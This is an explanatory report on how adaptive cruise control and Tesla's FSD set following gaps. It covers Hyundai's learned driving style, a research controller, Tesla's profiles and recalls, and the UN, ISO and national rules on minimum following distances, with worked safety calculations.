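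Hyundai Motor Group gives the example of keeping a short distance in slow city traffic and a longer one in the fast lane. Any fixed time gap already does this, so learning improves on it only if the driver's time gap also changes with speed.

Kia owners can switch the function on in the car's settings menu. According to *Based on driving style*, a page from Kia's 2026 manuals, the car learns continuously, but only when the driver is driving. The car shows levels for distance, acceleration and reaction speed, which the driver can edit. Holding down the distance button switches between the learned style and the ordinary mode.

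If "only when the driver drives" means that learning stops while cruise control is on, pressing the accelerator during cruise control cannot wrongly teach the car to follow more closely. The car also cannot learn directly from how it follows under cruise control. It learns the driver's manual gap, but in several of the human studies, many people wanted a car that drove more calmly than they did. Drivers who want this can manually change the distance level without first changing how they drive.

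Hyundai tells owners that they must drive enough for the system to reflect their style, and that the car may not follow the learned style in snow, rain or fog, or on steep slopes. The manual doesn't say whether the car leaves more room in those conditions.

Hyundai Motor Group states that it programmed the system to avoid learning unsafe driving patterns. Neither its announcement nor the two manual pages define "unsafe" or give the shortest gap that the car can learn. Suppose a driver spends 60% of their following time at a gap of 0.8 seconds and the rest at 1.2, an average of 0.96 seconds. Several designs would fit Hyundai Motor Group's statement:

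- If the program discards every reading below 1.0 second, the car learns a gap of 1.2 seconds.
- If it averages all the readings and then applies a minimum of 1.0 second, the car learns 1.0 second.
- If it discards only readings below 0.7 seconds, the car learns 0.96 seconds, exactly as it would with no safeguard.

Like the clamp on Zhao and colleagues' learned gaps, a safeguard of this kind limits only the car's target gap. It may not apply to a level that the driver has edited by hand. Kia also warns that the car may behave differently with the learned style on and off, even when the levels are the same, so drivers cannot infer the learned gap from the displayed level.

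### Learning from the brake and accelerator

Oak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Personalized Car-Following Control With Online Parameter Adaptation*, describe a learning method in full and report a road test. One of them works at Hyundai Motor Company, though they don't present the method as the one in its production cars. They designed it for cars that keep their distance by regenerative braking, in which an electric motor slows the car by acting as a generator. The target distance is

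d = d_min + τ·v + b·(v − v_lead)²

The minimum distance d_min is fixed, at 10 m in the simulations. The method learns τ, which sets how much the following distance grows with speed, and b, which adds distance when the car is closing in on the one ahead. Because the 10 m is included at every speed, τ is shorter than the actual time gap. With τ = 0.5 seconds, a car following steadily at 25 m/s aims for a gap of 22.5 m, or 0.9 seconds.

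The car learns when the driver intervenes:

1. If the driver brakes because the gap feels too short, the program waits until the pressure on the pedal is steady and takes the gap at that moment as the preferred one. If the driver accelerates to close a gap that feels too long, it takes the gap at which they release the pedal.
2. If the difference between the two cars' speeds is small compared with the car's own speed, the program adjusts τ. Otherwise it adjusts b.
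3. A Kalman filter decides how large the adjustment should be. It corrects part of the error between the preferred gap and the one the formula predicted, and corrects more when its current estimate is uncertain or the measurement is reliable.

Suppose the car aims for 22.5 m at 25 m/s and the driver brakes until the gap is 30 m. Ignoring the small difference in speed, that gap corresponds to a τ of 0.8 seconds. If the filter corrects two thirds of the error, τ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, and the car aims for 27.5 m next time. The calculation is simple enough to run on an ordinary vehicle control unit. Oak and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, which can handle nonlinear relationships, but a standard Kalman filter would be enough because the distance is a weighted sum of τ and b.

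In simulations, learning reduced a virtual driver's braking by 35 to 50% and its use of the accelerator by 50 to 88%. The virtual driver and the controller used the same formula to choose the preferred gap, so the program only had to learn two numbers. Real drivers may not fit the formula as well. The lead vehicle slowed from 60 to 5 km/h over 100 seconds, an average deceleration of 0.15 m/s², which is far too gentle to test safety in an emergency.

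The road test produced better evidence of comfort. All five drivers found the distance control more comfortable with learning, without knowing which version they were using. In the published example, the difference between the car's gap and the preferred gap fell from more than 15 m to less than 1 m.

But the road test covered only drivers who braked because the car was too close, so learning lengthened the gap and increased the safety margin. Oak and colleagues tested learning from the accelerator, which shortens the gap, only in simulation. They describe no lower limit for τ. If repeated accelerator presses reduced τ to zero, the car would still aim for the fixed 10 m, which at 25 m/s is a time gap of only 0.4 seconds.

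### Tesla's Assertive profile and the rolling stop

Besides controlling speed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, changes lanes, makes turns and follows a route while the driver supervises. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved it, calls it a driver-controlled assistance system and stresses that the driver remains responsible.

In early 2022, drivers using Tesla's software, then called FSD Beta, could choose between the profiles Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs, Tesla meant the profiles to let drivers control following distance, lane changes, rolling stops and behaviour at yellow lights. Chill kept a larger following distance. CarExpert reported that Assertive followed more closely and changed lanes more often. Neither report gives the gaps in metres or seconds, and InsideEVs notes that the profiles were hard to tell apart in normal driving.

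The official recall documents deal with rolling stops, in which the car passed through an all-way stop, a junction where stop signs require traffic from every direction to halt, without stopping completely. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* list the same conditions. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Visibility had to be sufficient, with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and every road entering it had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

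Reports differ on which Tesla profiles let the car roll through stop signs. Claims Journal (2022) reports that drivers opted into this by choosing Assertive, the most aggressive profile. The Drive reports that the car could also do it in Average.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then recalled 53,822 cars, the figure in NHTSA's acknowledgement. To remove the rolling stop, Tesla planned to send the cars a software update in early February, according to Consumer Reports. Tesla acknowledged that rolling through a stop sign might increase the risk of collision, but knew of no crashes or injuries. The recall concerned only the rolling stop, so it didn't require Tesla to lengthen Assertive's following distance.

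Tesla tried to make the rolling stop safe by allowing it only at low speed and when nobody was near. It was still illegal because the state laws in question require a complete stop whatever the traffic, and it led to a recall even though drivers chose the profile themselves. A regulator can clearly determine whether a car stopped at a stop sign, but an outsider can't judge a "closer gap" without knowing how close it is.

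### From three profiles to Mad Max

By April 2025 drivers could choose Chill, Standard or Hurry, and set how far above the detected speed limit the car could go. In October 2025 Tesla added Sloth and Mad Max. The release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, describe Mad Max as faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes. More assertive profiles now also had higher maximum speeds. A scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which had adjusted the speed offset, now changed the profile.

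In August 2026, Tesla's Model 3 manual still listed all five profiles, with Sloth as the default. Its page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes them as follows.

| Profile | Speed | Lane choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit | Not described |
| Chill | Drives in slower lanes | Minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
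| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes |

The available profiles vary by car and country. For older Model S cars, Tesla listed only Chill, Standard and Hurry in August 2026. When version 14 of the software reached Australia in June, The Driven found every profile except Mad Max.

Following distance no longer appears in these descriptions, although the 2022 profiles controlled it, among other things. The profiles may still differ in their gaps, but a driver cannot tell from the manual.

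A faster profile needs more room when it approaches slower traffic, even if every profile keeps the same time gap. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and the car behind can brake at 3 m/s², a car arriving at 30 m/s loses 4 m of its gap while slowing to the leader's speed, and one arriving at 35 m/s loses 17 m.

Tesla promoted its Mad Max mode by reposting a description of it as a sports-car mode that could weave through traffic. The post, quoted in Stocktwits' *NHTSA Reportedly Probing Tesla's 'Mad Max' Driver Assist Mode For Safety Details*, ended with "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." In the Federal Highway Administration's simulator, people who imagined being in a hurry followed about a second closer than they normally did. A profile for drivers who are late may therefore appeal to people when they are less cautious about gaps than usual.

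Some drivers reported on social media that Tesla's Mad Max mode exceeded speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. The agency said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

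That investigation covers FSD as a whole and doesn't single out Mad Max. NHTSA told Tesla in a December letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), that it would assess how well FSD detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. The list of 58 reports therefore can't show whether people who chose aggressive profiles crashed more often.

### What the Belgian test measured

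The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested FSD in July 2026 and published its results in September. It drove one Model 3 for about 400 km over three days, mainly to see how the car behaved on streets with many pedestrians and cyclists. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026), citing the group's 36-page study, reports that the car ran version 14.2.2.6 in the Standard profile with the speed offset at zero. The driver had therefore not asked the car to exceed the limit.

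The car drove too fast anyway on 16 of 29 road segments in Brussels with a 30 km/h limit. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) gives an average speed of 44 km/h for those 16 segments, but Carscoops explains that this averages the highest speed on each segment, so the car's mean speed was lower. The car also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in five of 12 residential "home zones". Citing the World Health Organization, Johanna.be says a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to be killed in a collision at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

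The screen showed too high a limit on about nine in ten of the tested 30 km/h segments. In some cases the car briefly displayed the 30 km/h sign it had detected, then went back to showing 50. These errors weaken the argument that the driver can simply supervise, because a driver who relies on the screen has no reason to slow down.

The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, and the driver had to stop several of these attempts. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a passage from the study saying that the car did not show the correct speed limit on any of six such streets. Despite that headline, Johanna.be found that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

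The test in Johanna.be's summary shows that a Tesla can break the speed limit even when the driver picks a moderate profile and no speed offset. It doesn't show whether Standard follows too closely, because the summary gives no measurements of the gap to the vehicle ahead. The test covered one profile on one car, with one software version and selected roads, so it also can't show how Mad Max or Sloth would have behaved on the same streets or how often other Teslas speed.

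RDW promised to consider the report in its monitoring, and Tesla didn't respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, called it a learning system that adapts over time and said the driver remained "100% responsible".

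### Responsibility and published data

Hyundai and Tesla both make the driver responsible for the gap. In its manual, Hyundai tells drivers to always check their speed and distance, and disclaims responsibility for crashes or traffic violations that the driver causes. A driver who selects Distance 1 can look up the gap it sets, which is 25 m at 90 km/h, but a driver who uses a learned style has chosen only to have their driving copied and may not know how closely they usually follow.

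A Tesla driver makes a more deliberate choice, since someone who selects the Mad Max profile doesn't expect a cautious car. But the profile's name and the manual cover only speed and lane changes, so drivers have to find out the following gap on the road. If they are to be held responsible for that gap, listing it in seconds next to each profile would be a reasonable minimum.

Hyundai argues mainly that learning a driver's style makes cruise control more comfortable and encourages more drivers to use it. The announcement and the manuals give no crash rates, override rates or measured gaps for cars with the learned style. No published test therefore supports Hyundai's claim that the system avoids unsafe patterns, while the research systems have at least some simulator results.

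Tesla defends FSD with collision statistics, reporting seven times fewer collisions in the United States with FSD engaged. Its first Dutch figures, published by Tesla North (2026), cover 10 April to 5 June 2026 and are detailed enough to examine.

| Road type | Distance with FSD | Collisions with FSD | Distance driven manually | Collisions in manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 16.6 million km | 0 | 158.7 million km | 33 |
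| Other roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | 152.9 million km | 109 |

Tesla concludes that FSD had 3.5 times fewer collisions per kilometre than manual driving. Part of that difference comes from the roads, because drivers covered 70% of their FSD distance on highways, where collisions are rarer, but only 51% of their manual distance. At the manual collision rates for each type of road, drivers would have had about 8.4 collisions over the FSD distance. Only three occurred, 2.8 times fewer. If FSD made no difference, the chance of three or fewer collisions would be about 3%, so the result is encouraging but based on very few crashes. The comparison also measures the car and its supervising driver together, and drivers may switch FSD off in difficult traffic.

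By late July, Tesla was reporting 5.2 times fewer collisions over 65 million km in five European countries, along with sharp falls in harsh and emergency braking, according to Thai (2026). Fewer harsh stops would be some evidence against very short gaps, because a car that follows closely has to brake hard more often. But the reported figures combine all profiles, so low collision rates in Sloth or Chill could hide a higher rate in Mad Max.

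In *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European approval, Tesla also asks permission for FSD to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. A Tesla study released in September 2026 found that cars using FSD match the speed of other vehicles and do not speed excessively. Matching traffic could reduce speed differences between cars, but it doesn't address the Belgian finding that FSD showed its driver the wrong limit.

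Critics object that the statistics come from Tesla. According to a 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, they give a distorted picture of FSD's safety. Norway's roads administration found the company's figures hard to reconcile with official accident statistics, newmobility.news reports. Outsiders also lack the records to check individual cases. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons two of its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes before fatal crashes, and that RDW's approval file is not public.

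Tesla is still seeking wider approval in Europe, where it now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for an EU vote. The most useful new evidence on following gaps would be the share of driving time that cars in each profile spend less than one second behind the vehicle ahead. Hyundai could publish the same figure for its learned style, and the shortest gap the system will learn.

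## What vehicle regulations require of the following gap

UN rules set a minimum following gap in metres, at least at low speed, for cars that drive in their lane without supervision. They set no such minimum for cars that the driver must supervise, which include all the production systems in the previous section. The rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and many countries in Europe and beyond use them to approve new vehicles.

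### A table of gaps for unsupervised lane keeping

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed in place of the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), limited them to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h.

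At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must keep a distance of at least

d_min = v · t_front

where v is its own speed in m/s and t_front is a time gap from this table.

| Speed | Time gap, cars and vans | Distance | Time gap, buses and lorries | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 1.2 s | 2.4 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 1.4 s | 3.9 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 1.6 s | 8.9 m |
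| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 1.8 s | 15.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 2.0 s | 22.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 2.2 s | 30.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 2.4 s | 40.0 m |

Speeds between the rows require linear interpolation. At 45 km/h (12.5 m/s), the minimum time gap is halfway between 1.4 and 1.5 seconds, so a car needs a gap of 1.45 × 12.5 = 18.1 m. A driver who prefers a 1.0-second gap would follow at 12.5 m, but the system would have to stay 5.6 m further back.

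From 10 km/h upwards, the time gap for cars is one second plus a hundredth of a second for every km/h. The braking formula has the same shape. For two vehicles at the same speed, dividing it by that speed gives

time gap = r + (v/2)·(1/b − 1/b_lead)

which also rises in a straight line. The column for cars matches this formula if the car responds after one second and brakes at about 4.7 m/s² behind a leader that brakes at 7 m/s². The column for heavy vehicles matches it with a response time of 1.2 seconds and braking of 3.5 m/s². Other pairs of braking rates fit equally well, such as 5.8 m/s² behind 10 m/s² for cars, so the table doesn't reveal which values its drafters had in mind, if any.

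The car may temporarily come closer than the minimum distance in the table when another vehicle cuts in or the leader slows down. It must then restore the distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. UNECE also asks for strategies against string instability, in which each car in a line brakes harder than the one in front, so a small slowdown grows down the line.

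The car must also not hit a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in too close. A carmaker whose system brakes weakly or responds slowly must therefore leave a longer gap than the table gives.

For cut-ins, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

closing speed / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other vehicle crosses into the lane. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the second for a response time of 0.35 seconds. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h meets a vehicle that moves in at a steady 80 km/h. The closing speed is 5.6 m/s and the limit is 0.81 seconds, so the car must cope with a cut-in only 4.5 m ahead. This duty assumes that the merging vehicle keeps its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

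### National rules above 60 km/h

At higher speeds, the system must keep the minimum following distance set by the country it is driving in. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a page from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that a working group was already preparing this link to traffic rules in 2021. According to RDW's *ALKS*, a manufacturer must name the countries for which it seeks approval, and the system must comply with their traffic rules.

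Those rules can be hard to turn into a setting. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. They give no number for cars, although lorries over 3.5 tonnes must keep 50 m on motorways at speeds above 50 km/h. The number for cars is in the schedule of fines, under which drivers travelling above 80 km/h risk a fine if their distance in metres is less than a quarter of their speed in km/h. That minimum is 25 m at 100 km/h, and a time gap of 0.9 seconds at any speed. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* cites the German motoring club ADAC's recommendation of twice that gap, 1.8 seconds.

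If a carmaker treated 0.9 seconds as the German minimum, its car could follow 22.5 m behind another at 90 km/h, closer than the 26.7 m it must keep at 60 km/h. The car would still have to avoid hitting a leader that braked fully. If the leader braked at 9 m/s² and the car at 8 m/s², a 22.5 m gap would leave the car about 0.7 seconds to respond. A fast system could manage that on a dry road with good tyres, but with almost no margin.

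China's rule for motorway drivers is far stricter. They must stay at least 100 m behind the vehicle ahead when driving above 100 km/h, and at least 50 m behind at lower speeds. At 108 km/h, 100 m is a time gap of 3.3 seconds, much longer than the longest setting on either a Hyundai or the BMW in Munich. Most US states set no numerical minimum and instead forbid following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent".

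### A notice at two seconds for supervised systems

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. It does not cover cruise control that keeps its distance without steering. Systems it does cover must aim to maintain "appropriate distances from other road users", but the regulation gives no figure for these distances. UNECE uses "aim to" for requirements that a system should generally meet but sometimes can't.

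A clause called safe headway assistance deals with the gap the driver sets. The system has to help the driver comply with national rules on following distance. A car or van does enough if it meets either of these conditions:

- It permanently shows the current gap setting while the system is active.
- When the driver first activates the system on a trip, it tells them if the gap setting is below two seconds.

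Neither condition stops a driver from choosing a short gap. A carmaker that always displays the setting never has to give the notice, and the clause doesn't require the display to be in seconds, so a row of bars might be enough. If a carmaker relied on the notice instead, drivers would see it at three of the four gap settings on the BMW in Munich (1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds) and at three of the four on a Hyundai. Drivers who see the same message on nearly every trip will probably stop reading it.

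The clause on showing the gap setting is hard to apply to personalised systems. A learned gap may change with speed, so there may be no single setting to show. A profile such as Tesla's Hurry affects speed, lane changes and perhaps the gap, and it isn't clear whether displaying the profile's name would count as showing the gap setting.

UNECE prohibits the system from letting the driver set a default offset above the detected speed limit, the kind of option Tesla has offered. No similar rule prevents a driver from setting a gap shorter than the national minimum. In Germany, a car could permanently display a gap of 0.8 seconds and satisfy the clause on headway, but its driver could still be fined.

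The regulation protects drivers at short gaps in other ways. The car must have automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system must not switch off, and the system must check that the driver is still paying attention. Both help only after the leader has started to brake. The manufacturer must also monitor cars in use, but an event counts as safety-critical only if a collision injures someone or sets off airbags or similar devices, so months of driving at a 0.8-second gap would not count.

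### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations published a proposal for the 02 series of amendments, the second major revision of Regulation 171. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists safe headway assistance among the proposal's subjects but mentions no minimum gap, and the headway clause was already in the original regulation. The main additions are manoeuvres the system starts by itself away from motorways, periods when drivers may take their hands off the wheel, and closer monitoring of their attention.

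At a meeting in January, before the vote on the revision, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision adds new uses and isn't meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring of drivers but was concerned that the hands-off provisions might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. If drivers relax when their hands are off the wheel, they will respond later when the vehicle ahead brakes, and a gap that was long enough with hands on the wheel may be too short.

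The member countries adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries then have six months to object before an amendment becomes binding, as they did for earlier changes to this regulation (United Nations, 2025), so the revision can't have taken effect by early December 2026. A late change listed by GlobalAutoRegs adds 1 September 2029 as a date for ending acceptance of certain type approvals, presumably those granted under older versions.

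A separate proposal from May 2026 would change the original version's notice about gaps under two seconds. GlobalAutoRegs mentions a new footnote defining when the powertrain starts, which suggests the change concerns when the car must give the notice.

### The cruise control standard

Ordinary adaptive cruise control has its own international standard, ISO 15622. Unlike a UN regulation, it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The standard requires the shortest gap a driver can select to be at least 0.8 seconds, and at speeds above 8 m/s (29 km/h) it also requires at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. A cautious driver therefore has a suitable choice, but the car does not have to start with it.

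The standard requires little braking. A system designed to stop behind a stopping vehicle must be able to do so when it is following steadily and the vehicle ahead brakes gradually from below 10 m/s (36 km/h). The owner's manual must state how hard the system can brake. Few drivers are likely to look up that figure, but those who do could use it to work out how much a chosen gap protects them.

According to Standardland's *ISO 15622*, a Czech summary of the standard, the system may adapt the time gap without the driver's involvement, for example in bad weather, but may not go below the minimum the driver has set. Under that rule, a car could lengthen the gap automatically but would need the driver's consent to learn a shorter one. It is less clear whether pressing the accelerator, as in Zhao and colleagues' system, counts as setting a new minimum.

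ISO is preparing a fourth edition to replace the 2018 edition. The draft has reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote on it.

### Fully automated cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted its first rules for cars that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable safety risk through a safety case (a documented argument backed by evidence), tests and monitoring of cars in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafters chose to rely more on these than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

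This approach is unlikely to include a table of minimum gaps like the one in Regulation 157, and neither summary mentions such a table or a limit on the driving styles passengers can choose. A carmaker that offered an aggressive style would presumably have to cover it in its safety case. A regulator could then ask for the car's failure rate in that style, like the one *PADriver* reported for its fast mode.

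The new regulation, number 185, isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The forum also adopted parallel global rules under a different treaty, whose members include the United States and China. Each country has to write those rules into its own law.

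The United States appears to have no federal minimum gap for cruise control. NHTSA responded to Tesla's Mad Max profile by asking for information and stressing the driver's responsibility. In January 2026, China was still developing a national standard corresponding to Regulation 171. China's 100 m rule applies to the driver, who is responsible for complying even if the car offers shorter settings.

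### What the numbers assume

The table compares these figures at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The fourth column shows how hard the leader can brake without a collision if the follower responds after one second and brakes at 5 m/s². The last column shows how quickly the follower must respond if it brakes at 5 m/s² and the leader at 7 m/s².

| Rule | Time gap | Distance | Leader's braking limit | Response time needed |
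|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest setting under ISO 15622 | 0.8 s | 24 m | 4.7 m/s² | Impossible |
| German threshold for fines | 0.9 s | 27 m | 4.8 m/s² | 0.04 s |
| ADAC recommendation | 1.8 s | 54 m | 6.8 m/s² | 0.9 s |
| Notice under Regulation 171 | 2.0 s | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² | 1.1 s |
| Regulation 157, if its table continued | 2.1 s | 62 m | 7.8 m/s² | 1.2 s |
| Chinese motorway rule | 3.3 s | 100 m | 22.5 m/s² | 2.5 s |

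The Chinese figure of 22.5 m/s² is more than twice what ordinary car brakes can achieve, so a 100 m gap protects against any real braking under these assumptions. The two shortest gaps are safe only if both cars brake equally hard and the follower responds within 0.8 or 0.9 seconds. The gaps of around two seconds also allow for somewhat weaker brakes.

All of these gaps give much less protection to a car that can brake at no more than 3 m/s². With a one-second response, a two-second gap is enough only if the leader brakes at up to 3.8 m/s², and even a 100 m gap is enough only up to 5.6 m/s². Responsibility-sensitive safety would require more than 100 m for such a car behind a leader braking at 7 m/s². A legal minimum in seconds therefore can't guarantee safety unless the law also covers response and braking, as Regulation 157 does.

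### Should the law fix a minimum?

The main argument for a legal minimum gap is that people in the car ahead share the risk without having chosen it, and can do little to lengthen the gap behind them. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the leader brakes at 7 m/s², and the follower starts braking at 5 m/s² one second later. If the initial gap is 24 m (0.8 seconds), the follower hits the leader at a closing speed of 41 km/h. At 54 m (1.8 seconds), the closing speed falls to 15 km/h, and at 60 m there is no collision.

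In the Federal Highway Administration's staged emergency, drivers who followed closely crashed about as often as the others, which gives no reason to exempt drivers who feel confident at short gaps from a minimum gap. In Benmimoun and colleagues' field test, setting a minimum gap seems to have made very short gaps rarer on real roads.

A numerical requirement is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can measure whether a car keeps a 1.0-second gap but can't easily test whether it aims for an "appropriate" distance.

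The most serious objection to a long minimum gap is that it could reduce traffic flow. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane can carry about 2,300 cars an hour at a gap of 1.4 seconds, the average in the Washington road study, but only about 1,660 at 2.0 seconds, or 28% fewer. Real motorways seldom run full at that speed, and the loss would grow only as more drivers used such systems, but a two-second minimum could add to congestion on busy roads. A minimum of 1.0 second would hardly affect the average driver.

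Drivers also worry that other cars will move into a long gap, as one of Wang and colleagues' participants did. Each cut-in causes only a small delay. If a car merges into the middle of a 60 m gap at 30 m/s, the follower has to drop back by about 33 m, delaying it by 1.1 seconds. Cut-ins may annoy drivers more than such a short delay would suggest, and none of the experiments measured how much more often cars cut in when the gap is longer. Regulation 157 lets the car restore its distance gently, which avoids the worst practical problem.

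Only weak evidence suggests that a minimum gap would make drivers switch the system off. Drivers in Wang and colleagues' study overrode a controller with a long gap more than their personal models, but that controller also responded sluggishly. Most drivers in the Washington study accepted a longer gap at low speeds than they kept when driving manually, and the Porsche drivers seldom intervened because of the gap.

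*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) argues that a fixed minimum time to collision suits only some speeds and can endanger people and hold up traffic at others. It proposes a threshold based on braking ability. With braking at 6 m/s², this threshold is 4 seconds at 86 km/h and 0.8 seconds at 18 km/h. The calculation assumes that the car responds instantly, so a regulator would have to add time for the sensors and brakes to respond.

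The criticism applies less to a minimum time gap, because the required distance already grows with speed. Regulation 157 also lengthens the time gap as speed rises. It requires the car to avoid hitting a leader that brakes fully, so a carmaker with better brakes and faster responses can add less distance. That requirement is harder to apply to supervised systems, where the outcome may depend on how quickly the driver reacts. For those systems, a minimum of about one second would prevent the closest following without overriding most drivers, but the car would still rely on the driver or the emergency brake when the leader brakes harder than the cruise control can.
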